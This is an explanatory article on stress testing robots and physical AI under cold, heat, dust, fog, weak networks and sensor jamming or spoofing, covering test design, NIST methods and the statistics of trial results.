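# Testing robots under environmental stress, sensor spoofing and degraded conditions

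## How the environment reaches a robot's decisions and movements

Stress testing a robot means deliberately worsening the conditions around it to see when and how it fails. These conditions include heat, cold, dust, water, darkness, fog, electrical interference, a weak network and false sensor signals. The robots range from ground vehicles and factory arms to humanoids, drones and self-driving cars. All are forms of physical AI, meaning AI systems that sense the physical world and act in it through a machine. Their software turns measurements into movement, often with no person checking each step, so a condition that only corrupts a measurement can still cause a collision.

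Makers usually publish operating limits, which state the temperature, light, weather and connectivity conditions in which they intend a robot to work. Regulators of self-driving vehicles call much the same thing an "operational design domain", and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions in it. Clearpath Robotics' *Operating Conditions*, a manual for software that steers unmanned ground vehicles outdoors, allows drizzle and powdery snow but rules out ice, loose gravel and heavy rain or snow. For customers who must drive in heavy snow anyway, it advises caution and says the vehicle will navigate properly with collision avoidance switched off. The vehicle can therefore keep moving beyond its limits, but without the function that protects bystanders.

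### From sensor to motor

*SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on robotic vehicles, divides the path from sensing to movement into three stages. In perception, software turns raw sensor readings into an estimate of the robot's state, which includes its position and speed as well as its surroundings, such as obstacles, lanes and pedestrians. In planning, the software chooses a route and repeatedly chooses the next move along it. In control, it converts each move into commands for the motors. The robot's movement changes what its sensors pick up next, and the cycle repeats.

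Much of a robot's software depends on its estimate of its own position. Many robots use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map and finds its place in it. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, describes a restaurant robot that works from a map of the room. One program combines laser scans with a count of wheel movement, keeps a running probability of where the robot is, and sends its best estimate to the navigation software. Other programs run in parallel at different speeds. A late or mistaken estimate therefore affects parts of the system whose own sensors and code are working correctly.

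Some newer robots merge the stages into a single neural network. One type, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Xu and colleagues left such single-network systems out of their 2022 survey as largely academic. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, treats them as a growing class. The environment affects these systems through the same sensors, but they may not produce a separate estimate of position or obstacles that engineers can inspect.

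### A delivery robot on a cold, foggy night

Suppose a pavement robot sets out to deliver a meal late in the evening. The temperature is below freezing, the street is foggy and the radio link is weak. The robot carries cameras, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and a receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS and Galileo. A remote operator can step in.

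Cold first affects a robot's machinery. Lever (2004), in a report for the US Army Corps of Engineers, warned that the effects of cold on lubricants, materials and batteries can leave a robot unable to operate at all. Ice on the pavement also affects the robot's estimate of its position. When a wheel spins without grip, the robot still counts the rotation as distance travelled, so it overestimates how far it has moved.

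Fog and darkness affect a robot through its sensors. Fog droplets scatter light, which reduces contrast in camera images, weakens the lidar echoes from real objects and sometimes adds stray echoes from the fog itself. The planner then works from a picture of nearby obstacles that omits real ones or includes false ones.

A weak Wi-Fi link causes two problems, both of which appear in Clearpath's manual. Its vehicles refine their satellite position with corrections that a base station sends over Wi-Fi. With standard sensors, the position is accurate to within 5 cm, but accuracy can fall when the corrections stop arriving. The vehicle keeps driving in the meantime, and Clearpath Robotics' *Safety* warns that the operator may no longer be able to stop it from the web interface. The vehicle does halt if it goes out of range of the separate wireless stop device. Because the vehicle responds differently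 to the loss of each link, a connectivity test has to specify which one it cuts.

A formula that Or gives for a warehouse robot shows how such conditions add up. The distance a robot needs to stop is

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

where v is its speed, τ the delay between sensing and braking, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the answer is 0.95 metres. If a blocked view leaves only 0.8 metres of reliably clear space, the robot should not proceed, however plausible the planned move.

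The same formula applies to the delivery robot when fog leaves it 1.5 metres of clear space. If ice halves its braking deceleration, its stopping distance rises to 1.4 metres. If the delay doubles on dry ground, the distance is 1.25 metres. The robot can stop in time in either case, but ice and the longer delay together raise the distance to 1.7 metres, which is too far. No component has broken, and the robot would have passed tests that applied ice and delay separately.

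### Three kinds of failure

In the simplest case, the delivery robot's battery fails or a joint seizes, the robot stops, and a tester can record the temperature at which it happened.

In a detected degradation, the robot's own checks show that its data or condition is too poor for it to continue. The check can be as simple as a temperature limit. According to Robomow's support page *What happens if it is very cold outside*, the company's robotic lawnmower stays in its base station below 5 °C and drives back there if the temperature drops while it is mowing.

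The remaining case is silent failure, in which a system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world. The software keeps running and the motors follow its commands. Navigation engineers had a measure for this well before the current generation of robots. *Reliable GNSS Localization Against Multiple Faults Using a Particle Filter Framework* (2021) defines integrity risk as the probability that the position error exceeds a set limit while the monitoring software still declares the system available. *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions* (2023) uses the related term "hazardously misleading information" for a dangerous position error that has not triggered any fault detector.

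Silent failures are the hardest of the three to find, partly because the robot's logs record the wrong estimate as though it were right. Only a separate measurement of the true position or the true obstacle exposes the error. A silent failure can also be harmless. Under Or's formal definition, one occurs whenever the system permits an action that the true situation does not justify, or that the available evidence is too thin to support. A robot that rounds a corner using an outdated map and happens to meet nobody has failed silently, but it still delivers the meal, which raises its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task as defined.

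There may also be no defect to find. The European Commission's regulation distinguishes hazards caused by malfunctions from those that arise without any system fault. Its examples of hazards without a fault include missed detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight.

GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) describes two accidents in Chicago in March 2026. A Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter. It was cloudy and about 2 °C on both days. Serve's chief executive said that three sensors had failed at once, in a design that relies on each to catch what the others miss. Coco blamed muted light, which made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator who chose to steer through the shelter. These are the companies' own accounts, and "failed" may well mean that Serve's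 sensors missed the glass, not that they broke. Backup sensors add little protection if they share a weakness. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that winter dirt makes glass easier to detect and that rain can wash the dirt off, so a clean shelter is a harder test than a dirty one.

Researchers are building software monitors to catch such errors as they happen. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents one called Sentinel. It uses a statistical test to flag erratic behaviour, in which the robot's intended actions change abruptly from moment to moment. It also uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to identify when a robot is smoothly and consistently doing the wrong thing. The paper offers no formal guarantee that Sentinel will detect a failure, and Sentinel is designed to detect failures under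 way, not predict them.

### Fallback behaviour

A robot's fallback behaviour is what it does when it detects that it cannot continue safely. According to Or, the robot can modify the planned action, block it, switch to a backup such as a safe stop, or pass the decision to a person. For self-driving vehicles, the European Commission's regulation describes a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

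Stopping is not safe for every robot. Cutting the power usually makes a fixed factory arm safe, but a walking humanoid without power falls over, and the fall may do more harm than the original hazard, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. A drone that cuts its motors comes down wherever it is. ISO, the international standards body, has a committee draft of safety requirements for industrial robots that must actively balance, as a walking humanoid does.

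Task success and fallback need to be measured separately, as the trials in *RoboMonitor* (2026) illustrate. A real robot packing reels completed 35 of 40 trials, but there were 18 failure events across the 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13 of those. Another robot might complete 35 trials with no monitor, and its other five could be far more dangerous. The monitor also triggered no unnecessary recoveries, which matters because a robot that halts at every minor disturbance is safe but cannot do its job.

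A fallback can also depend on something that has degraded. The delivery robot in the fog may correctly detect that its lidar data are poor and call the remote operator, but the radio link is failing and the operator has to rely on cameras that can't see through the fog. Even an operator who receives the video may choose badly, as happened in the Coco accident.

### Weather, interference and attack

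Fog and frost are natural stresses. Accidental interference comes from other equipment, such as a nearby motor or transmitter that induces stray signals in a robot's wiring. In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the disturbance for its effect. The sensor may receive much the same input in all three cases, but the odds differ. Weather records can indicate how often a robot will meet thick fog, whereas an attacker can pick the place and moment at which the robot copes worst. An attack can also affect robots it was not aimed at, as when a transmitter meant for a military target stops a passing delivery drone from determining its position.

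Jamming and spoofing attacks recur throughout this field. Jamming drowns out a genuine signal with noise, while spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as genuine. In *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers spoofing of satellite navigation the greater safety risk. Pilots typically notice jamming at once because systems stop receiving signals, while a false position can pass for a true one. In its public monitoring of flight data, EASA (2026) treats poor position quality across several aircraft in one area as a sign of jamming, and a jump between two reported positions that would require an impossible speed as a possible sign of spoofing.

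Jamming tends to cause degradation that a robot detects, while spoofing tends to cause a silent failure, but the distinction is not strict. EASA notes that the side effects of jamming can resemble spoofing, and vice versa, depending on how an aircraft's systems are connected. Ordinary features of the environment, such as reflections in a shop window, can also mislead a sensor.

False sensor data can cause errors several processing steps later. In one attack that Xu and colleagues describe, fake laser echoes make a car detect a nonexistent obstacle and brake hard on a motorway. In another, small, continuous shifts in the GPS position lead a vehicle to the wrong destination. In a third, false motion-sensor readings trigger needless image stabilisation, which blurs the picture and causes the software to misidentify what is in it. Their survey mapped 103 such combinations of false input and affected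 function, of which earlier research had demonstrated only 26.

### Where tests take place

Testers can create these conditions in five kinds of setting. Software simulation runs the robot's programs in a virtual world. A hardware-in-the-loop rig feeds artificial signals to real components. For example, a navigation receiver on a bench can process the satellite signals it would receive on a journey. A chamber exposes all or part of a robot to controlled cold, heat, dust, fog or radio waves. A test ground gives the whole robot room to move, and live deployment puts it among the public.

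| Setting | What testers control | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Weather, light, obstacles, timing and every sensor reading | Any physics that the model omits or simplifies, including wear and friction |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | The signals that reach the real components, and their timing | The parts that the rig replaces, and how the signals would arise outdoors |
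| Chamber | One or a few physical stresses, at a set level and for a set time | Long routes, traffic, speed and most combinations of stresses |
| Test ground | Layout, obstacles and the movement of other vehicles | Natural weather on demand, and people who do not know about the test |
| Live deployment | Route, hours and supervision | Exact repetition, and a full record of what was really there |

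The last entry affects whether testers notice silent failures. In slides for a 2019 International Telecommunication Union workshop, Spence compared what testers know in each setting. In a virtual test they know every object and its movement, but the vehicle's motion is only modeled. On a track they still know the objects, and the vehicle's motion is real. On public roads they have little independent information to check the robot's estimate against, and rely largely on their own notes and on records of when the automated system disengages. Testers thus know less of the truth as tests become more realistic, which makes a confident error easiest to miss on public roads.

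Engineers partly overcome this by combining test settings. Chur and colleagues describe replaying recorded field data in the laboratory, where staff can examine a real scene repeatedly without risk to anyone. In *Creating an all weather driver* (2025), the self-driving company Waymo reports that it provokes loss of grip on ice on closed courses, uses a snow chamber, drives in several cities in winter, and continues testing in simulation after the snow has melted.

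Research leans towards simulation. Chur and colleagues counted 43 papers chiefly about simulation and 13 about real-world testing, though a separate category of 41 papers on field-based testing makes the difference less clear. Cost and repeatability explain much of the preference. The drawback is the reality gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and on hardware. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum approved in June 2026, require manufacturers to supply evidence from simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and to keep monitoring the vehicles in service, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

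## How a stress test is designed and scored

In a stress test, a robot performs the same task with and without an added condition, and testers attribute the difference in results to that condition. This attribution is valid only if everything else stays the same and the robot makes enough attempts for testers to distinguish a real decline from bad luck.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began developing tests in 2005 for response robots, the remotely operated machines that bomb squads, firefighters and soldiers send into danger. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes the tests as standards through its subcommittee E54.09. Saidi (2026), in *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program*, counts more than 20 published standards and says the work has informed over $300 million of robot purchases by other agencies.

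### From task to report

Testers first define the task and what counts as failure. Each NIST method has an apparatus, a procedure, a metric and a fault condition, according to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*. For example, one driving test in NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021) requires a robot to circle two obstacles while straddling a 24-metre line between them. A lap scores nothing if the line becomes visible beside the robot, or if anyone touches the robot or helps the operator.

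Loose success criteria produce false successes. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of the 200 scenarios in a simulated benchmark registered success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful, so a program that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The researchers excluded those five scenarios and watched a recording of every other reported success.

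Testers next measure a baseline, the robot's result on the same task without the added stress. They also record the robot's exact configuration, including its batteries, radio and sensors. NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* calls for a complete retest after any change to that configuration. For drones, NIST starts with an indoor course, where testers control wind and lighting, then moves the same tasks to a netted outdoor enclosure and finally to realistic training scenarios. The drop in performance between stages measures how much the environment hinders the drone and its pilot.

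Testers then choose the stress and its levels, which they need to state as numbers. NIST's guide, written around 2013, defines darkness as less than 0.1 lux, while the 2021 score sheet defines it as less than 1 lux. A robot could therefore pass "in the dark" on the newer sheet with up to ten times as much light as the guide allows. Testers also need to set a duration, because a robot that has spent five minutes in a freezing chamber may still have a warm battery.

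The order of the runs can also distort the result. If all the baseline runs come first, testers may mistake wear, a draining battery or a more practised operator for an effect of the stress. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends that testers comparing robot control programs interleave them and not know which one is running. Testers can do much the same with a stress they can switch on and off, such as network delay. A cold chamber takes too long to warm up between runs, so they need to repeat the baseline at the end instead. If the results no longer match the first baseline, the stress may have damaged the robot, or something else may have changed.

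A robot's baseline performance can vary between trials even without stress. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, adapted a standard positioning test for factory arms and ran it three times on each of two robots. A UR10e arm had an average displacement of 0.017 mm every time, with almost no variation. A Unitree G1 humanoid had noticeably different averages across the three trials, so a tester who measured its baseline only once could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a stress.

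The test report should give counts, the measured conditions and every fault. NIST's testers film the robot from at least two angles, along with the operator's screen and actions. They also fill out a separate form for each repair, noting the symptom, the remedy and the tools.

### Fixed levels and rising levels

A qualification test applies a stress at one fixed level, and the robot passes or fails. This suits a buyer with a known requirement, such as working overnight at −10 °C. But the test doesn't measure the robot's margin, so one that would fail at −11 °C gets the same pass as one that would run at −30 °C.

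The alternative is to raise the stress until the robot fails. Under NIST's guide, a test administrator can move to a harder setting after ten clean repetitions to find the limit of the robot's capabilities. In ManipulationNet, an international competition described by NIST (2026), robots similarly have to put pegs into progressively smaller holes.

In a rising test, a robot that has already been through four levels of heat reaches the fifth warm and worn, so its apparent limit may be lower than that of a fresh robot. A robot that fails 5% of the time at every level also has a 40% chance of at least one failure in ten attempts, so a test that stops at the first failure could, by chance, end at almost any level. Testers can reduce both problems by repeating the levels around the apparent limit with a rested robot.

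### Separate scores for separate capabilities

NIST opened its Robotics Test Facility in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in 2013. NIST's *Robotics Test Facility* lists enclosed bays where testers can measure sensing and endurance in controlled cold, heat and darkness. The building also has ramps, stairs and other obstacles, mostly made of cheap materials so that other laboratories can copy them.

A full evaluation usually consists of 20 to 30 tests and takes less than a week. The tests cover abilities such as climbing, handling objects, visual acuity, radio range and endurance, and NIST does not combine them into an overall score. Its guide states that "no single test method describes a robot's overall capabilities". Improving one ability often worsens another, as when adding an arm makes a robot worse at climbing stairs. An average would hide that trade-off, and a high speed on flat ground could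 offset an inability to see in the dark.

Buyers choose the tests that match their missions. They also set their own pass marks, as NIST's *Measuring and Comparing Response Robot Capabilities and Remote Operator Proficiency* (2020) explains. Developers can withhold a bad result, but NIST marks the results page "abstained" and advises buyers to treat an abstention on a critical test as a failure.

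The scores represent a robot at its best, because the developer supplies an expert operator who may practise on the apparatus beforehand. NIST says developers should not promise better performance than the scores show. Most of these robots depend on the operator. For those with some autonomy, the testers record the share of time the operator intervenes.

Humanoids do not yet have an equivalent. In May 2026 Aaron Prather of ASTM International said there was still "no agreed-upon way to measure what any of them can actually do", according to The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026). NIST's April 2026 proposal, *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, covers basic movement and handling and draws mostly on NIST's earlier test methods. It could supply the baseline that stress tests of humanoids need.

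### What a clean record proves

A robot that completes ten runs without failing may still fail often. If its true failure probability is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is roughly 3/n. A robot with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of having no failures in n trials.

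| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A failure rate that sounds low for a single step can still be too high for a long task. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a task with 50 independent steps, each of which succeeds 98% of the time. The robot completes the whole task only about 36% of the time.

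NIST sets a more modest standard of 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot meets it with no failures in 10 repetitions, one in 20 or three in 30. These thresholds are consistent with 80% confidence, since a robot with a true success rate of 80% has about a 19.5% chance of passing at one of the three stages. But NIST lets developers repeat a test as often as they like, with 30 repetitions in each later trial. After three retries, the same robot has about a 46% chance of having passed at least once. The score sheet records the trial number, which is worth checking before buying a robot.

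When some runs fail, testers can use the Wilson interval, which gives a plausible range for the true success rate. For an observed success rate p̂ in n trials, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the results for ten trials. Nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 60% to 98%, and seven with 40% to 89%. A robot that scores 9 out of 10 in a warm room and 7 out of 10 in the cold has therefore shown very little about cold. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a drop from 9 out of 10 is significant at the usual 5% level only if the stressed score is 3 out of 10 or lower.

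Small effects take far more runs to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 60% at the same significance level requires about 356 runs in each condition. With fewer runs, a test can even rank two robots in the wrong order. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) compared two real robots, Spot and Stretch, on doors and drawers in randomised arrangements. Spot did better on both, but its lead on drawers was 24 percentage points, barely above the 23-point minimum the data could resolve. In some small subsets of the drawer trials, Stretch did better.

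Testers can run fewer trials by scoring partial progress and by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that its method, which checks the evidence after each trial without inflating the error rate, needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with graded scores. Partial scores are less useful for safety questions, because a robot that gets 90% of the way across a road should not get 90% of the credit.

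All these formulas assume independent runs under constant conditions. Weng and colleagues cite evidence that real robots often drift over repeated movements, which violates that assumption. Thirty runs in one afternoon also test only one robot, with one battery and one set of seals, so they provide little information about how much units of the same model vary.

### The problem of combinations

Suppose a laboratory wants to test six stresses: cold, dust, darkness, fog, radio interference and network delay. With three levels of each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, or 21,870 runs at 30 repetitions each. If each set of 30 runs takes an hour, testing a single task would occupy the site for about 18 working weeks.

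NIST avoids this by applying environmental variables one at a time, but it does combine tasks. NIST (2022) describes robots that first repeat each test on its own and then reach for and handle objects while standing on ramps or uneven blocks.

A designed experiment varies several stresses at once, so each run provides information about all of them. In a balanced design with 27 conditions and 10 runs of each, every level of every stress appears in 90 of the 270 runs. That is enough for a useful estimate of each stress's average effect, provided the stresses do not interact much.

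If the stresses do interact, the plan can give misleading results. The delivery robot described earlier fails only when fog, ice and delay coincide. Testing every combination of these stresses, each present or absent, takes eight conditions. A common half-size plan uses four: no stress, fog with ice, fog with delay, and ice with delay. Delay is present exactly when just one of fog and ice is, so the results cannot separate the effect of delay from the joint effect of fog and ice. Worse, the robot would pass all four conditions, because none of them combines all three stresses.

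A covering array is another type of plan, in which every pair of levels from different stresses occurs together at least once. For the six stresses this takes 12 conditions, one fewer than testing a baseline plus each stress on its own. But 12 conditions can include at most 240 of the 540 possible three-way combinations.

| Plan for six stresses at three levels | Conditions | Runs at 30 each | Failures it can miss entirely |
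|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 729 | 21,870 | Those too rare to appear in 30 runs |
| Covering array for triples | 33 | 990 | Those that need four or more particular levels together |
| One stress at a time | 13 | 390 | Those that need two or more stresses together |
| Covering array for pairs | 12 | 360 | Those that need three or more particular levels together |

When a run in a covering array fails, testers also need further runs to find out which of the six levels caused the failure. Physical reasoning can help them choose where to look. For example, they can use the stopping-distance formula to predict the delivery robot's failure before any test.

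### Measures beyond the success rate

A success rate counts all failures equally. NIST's guide includes a fictional score sheet on which a robot loses a track, flips over and later loses its camera, yet passes with 27 successes in 30. Most research also relies on success rates, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), although some studies add partial credit, cycle time or the number of human interventions.

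Time to failure is a suitable measure for stresses that build up, such as heat and dust. If failures occur at a constant rate and a robot runs for T hours without one, the 95% upper bound on the hourly failure rate is about 3/T. After 100 hours without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about three failures per 100 hours. Under environmental stress, however, the failure rate is often not constant. For example, three robots that each run for one hour will not reveal a battery that fades after three hours in the cold.

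Testers should report collision counts alongside speed and distance, because a robot can avoid collisions in fog by moving very slowly. They should also record human interventions, because a rescue can make a failure look like a success. NIST allows up to three resets or minor repairs in a 30-repetition trial, each with a ten-minute limit, and documents every one.

Detection and recovery need separate scores as well. Suppose a robot succeeds at first with probability p, detects a failure with probability d, and recovers from a detected failure with probability r. Its final success rate is

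p + (1 − p)dr

With p = 0.8, d = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the final success rate is 89%, and only 2% of attempts end in an undetected failure. A robot with no failure detection that succeeds on 89% of first tries gets the same score, but all of its failures go undetected, which is 11% of attempts.

Recovery scores depend heavily on whether the scene is reset between attempts. In *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI models that control robots notice and fix their own failures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50% of first attempts and on 86.7% of tasks within three attempts. But for 34 of the 40 tasks, the test restored the original scene before each retry. A delivery robot that has knocked over a meal would have to recover without that reset.

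A robot may also recover without fixing the cause of the failure. *WorldLeague* (2026) tracked robots controlled by vision-language models after a command had stopped before completion. In 89% of cases, the robot completed at least one command within its next three decisions, but in 57%, the same kind of stop recurred within those three decisions.

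## Heat, cold, dust and water

Temperature, dirt and moisture usually affect a robot's body before its software. Engineers have tested vehicles, electronics and military equipment against these conditions for decades, and robot makers use many of the same chambers and standards. Most of these methods establish whether a part survives, but not whether the robot can still walk, grip or brake on time.

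### Cold

Cold slows the chemical reactions in a battery, which reduces the energy and peak current it can deliver. Cold also thickens the grease in the joints, so the motors need more current for the same movement. In *Cold Impacts on Vehicle Electrical Systems*, a report for the US Army, Stott, Callaghan and colleagues write that the effects on batteries and fluids are well documented, but the effects on a vehicle's electrical system as a whole are not.

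Grease also affects accuracy. In *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026) ran a joint like the one at the base of a heavy factory arm, and the joint's own friction warmed the grease from about 20 to 50 °C. They cite earlier measurements in which a 50 °C difference changed the friction parameters by 40 to 60%, and in which a joint's angle shifted by 0.0006° per degree of warming. Over a 30 °C warm-up, that shift would move the end of a one-metre arm by about 0.3 mm. An arm that starts work cold can therefore miss a tight tolerance that it meets an hour later. Standard industrial robots have no temperature sensor in the gearbox, and a thermometer on the outside would read too low, since in one run the housing stayed about 10 °C cooler than the grease.

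*Robotics in Snow and Ice* (2022) calls the literature on field trials in real cold "very sparse". In the most detailed recent trial, *One year in a forest* (2026), Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues drove a half-tonne ground vehicle through a Quebec forest on 35 days spread over a year, in temperatures from −34 to 25 °C. The vehicle used about twice as much power in winter as in summer, but cold accounts for only part of the increase because the team had also swapped its wheels for tracks to cope with snow. A battery module failure, which the team attributes to the temperatures combined with strong vibration, ended three deployments early. At −25 °C, one camera's automatic exposure failed. The camera kept sending images, all of them overexposed, so a check for missing data would not have caught the fault.

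*Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2021) describes an earlier trial with the same type of vehicle, in which one run ended with a flat battery. But a robot can fail before its battery runs out. In January 2019, University of Michigan researchers took Cassie, a two-legged robot, outside at −22 °C. According to Guinness World Records' *Lowest temperature endured by a bipedal robot*, it walked for over an hour and then collapsed. The operators had expected it to run out of power first, but the batteries still held about 60% of their charge, and the cause of the collapse remains unknown. Temperature and current readings from every joint might have identified it.

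Outdoor trials also tend to change several things at once. In *Self-Modifying Morphology Experiments with DyRET* (2018), researchers walked a four-legged robot in a laboratory, in a garage at about 4 °C and on a footpath at about −5 °C. The robot was much slower in the garage than in the laboratory. But the surfaces also differed, with carpet in the laboratory, smooth concrete in the garage, and snow, ice and gravel on the footpath, so the results cannot isolate the effect of temperature. Each walk lasted 120 seconds, too short for the cold to reach the inside of a battery.

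### Heat

An electric motor heats up mainly because of the current in its windings, and this heating grows with the square of the torque. In *RAIPAL* (2026), the developers of a humanoid arm measured the effect by driving each joint with a constant current in air at 20 °C. They fitted the readings with a first-order model, which for a motor that starts at air temperature has the form

T(t) = T_air + PR(1 − e^(−t/(RC)))

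where P is the power lost as heat, R the motor's resistance to shedding heat and C its heat capacity. The motor eventually settles at T_air + PR. If it must stay below 80 °C, moving the robot from a 20 °C room to a 50 °C one halves the heat loss it can sustain. Because that loss grows with the square of the torque, the torque it can hold indefinitely falls by about 29%. The robot may still lift the same load in a brief test, but it cannot keep doing so.

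Motors approach their final temperature slowly. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an extra 10 watts of heat in one motor of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, raises that motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by roughly 20 degrees in the long run. A test of a few minutes will therefore miss most of the temperature rise.

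The Go2 shuts down when any of its 12 leg motors reaches about 86 °C. Ségas and colleagues loaded one with 5 kg and had it walk at 1 metre per second in a 22 °C room. Under an ordinary learned walking program, it overheated after 19 minutes. They then trained a second program with a penalty on movements that would eventually overheat the hottest motors. With the same load and speed in a 26 °C room, the robot walked for 174 minutes, until its battery ran out, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the limit. Each figure comes from one run, but the robot walked about nine times as long with the second program, despite the warmer room.

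A thermal test result thus applies only to the robot, software and load tested, and a software update can invalidate it. The result also depends on air temperature, because the motors get roughly one degree hotter for each degree the air warms. The second program's 14 °C margin would therefore disappear at an air temperature of about 40 °C. Even without a load, a Go2 running Unitree's own software shut down after about two hours in a 27 °C room with charge left in its battery, so the battery alone does not determine how long the robot can work.

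Overheating protection can itself cause an accident. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team prepared a Unitree G1 humanoid for races in Beijing in August 2026. In early runs, the protection cut the motors after about 50 metres and the robot fell. The team added metal plates to carry heat away, trained the robot to use less hip torque, and wrote a limiter that kept it on its feet by slowing it when the electronics driving any motor passed 120 °C, 10 °C below the observed cutoff. In the 100-metre race, the temperature rose from 52 to 120 °C in 22 seconds, and the limiter began to slow the robot. In the 1,500 metres, which the robot ran at a lower speed, the temperature peaked at 119 °C after nearly eight minutes.

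A stalled joint is a harder case because its motor produces heat without moving. In *The Open Ant* (2026), developers loaded a small research robot until its joints could not move, commanded the joints to keep pushing, and recorded temperatures for an hour. The version with cheaper motors shut down at 72 °C after about 30 minutes. With heat sinks, the other version stayed below its 80 °C limit.

Heat also makes drones use more power to hover, because warm air is thinner and the rotors must work harder to hold the same weight. *Drone-Based Antenna Measurement System with Optimized Positioning and ASPIRE-Based NF-FF Transformation* (2026) estimates that hovering at 41 °C takes 5.5% more power than in a bench test at 9.2 °C. It predicts a flight time of 23 minutes, against a target of 20, and a motor casing temperature of 85 °C. These figures are calculations, which a hot-weather flight could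 check.

### Dust, moisture and ice

Dust wears moving surfaces and clogs filters and air vents. CP North America, a company that sells test chambers, lists overheating and fire among the hazards of dust because it restricts cooling. In the motor model above, a layer of dust raises R, and a 20% increase in R reduces the torque the motor can sustain by about 9%. The robot may show no fault until the first hot day, and a tester could easily blame the heat rather than the dust. Sealing a robot against dust also reduces cooling, because a closed case keeps out air.

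Water can enter a robot as vapor and condense inside it. In a room at 20 °C and 50% relative humidity, moisture condenses on any surface colder than about 9 °C. A delivery robot that comes in from a freezing street is therefore likely to collect water on its lenses and, if room air reaches them, on its circuit boards, where it can cause short circuits and corrosion. A sealed case only partly prevents this, because the air trapped inside also contains moisture.

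Ice is especially dangerous for drones. *A Survey of Medical Drones from Flight Dynamics, Guidance, Navigation, and Control* (2026) describes wind tunnel experiments in which ice on propellers reduced thrust and increased the power they needed. A drone with several rotors uses them for steering as well as lift, so ice can quickly make it lose control. In a test at −10 °C, one coating did not stop ice from forming, but it made the rotor shed ice more often.

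### Temperature and humidity chambers

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the IEC 60068-2 series of environmental tests. Each part covers one kind of exposure, and the buyer or product standard sets the severity.

| Standard | What testers do | What it can reveal in a robot |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60068-2-1, cold | Hold the specimen at a set low temperature | Weak batteries, stiff joints, failure to start |
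| IEC 60068-2-2, dry heat | Hold it at a set high temperature | Overheating motors, slowed processors |
| IEC 60068-2-14, change of temperature | Move it between cold and heat | Cracked joints between materials, leaking seals |
| IEC 60068-2-30, damp heat | Cycle it between warm and cooler humid air | Condensation, corrosion, poor insulation |

The cold test determines whether equipment can be "used, transported or stored at low temperature", and its current edition expressly excludes the effects of temperature changes (IEC, 2025). Boxan and colleagues recorded a 26 °C temperature swing in a single May day, and a delivery robot may go through a larger one each time it comes indoors. A robot that has passed only the cold test has not been shown to withstand either change.

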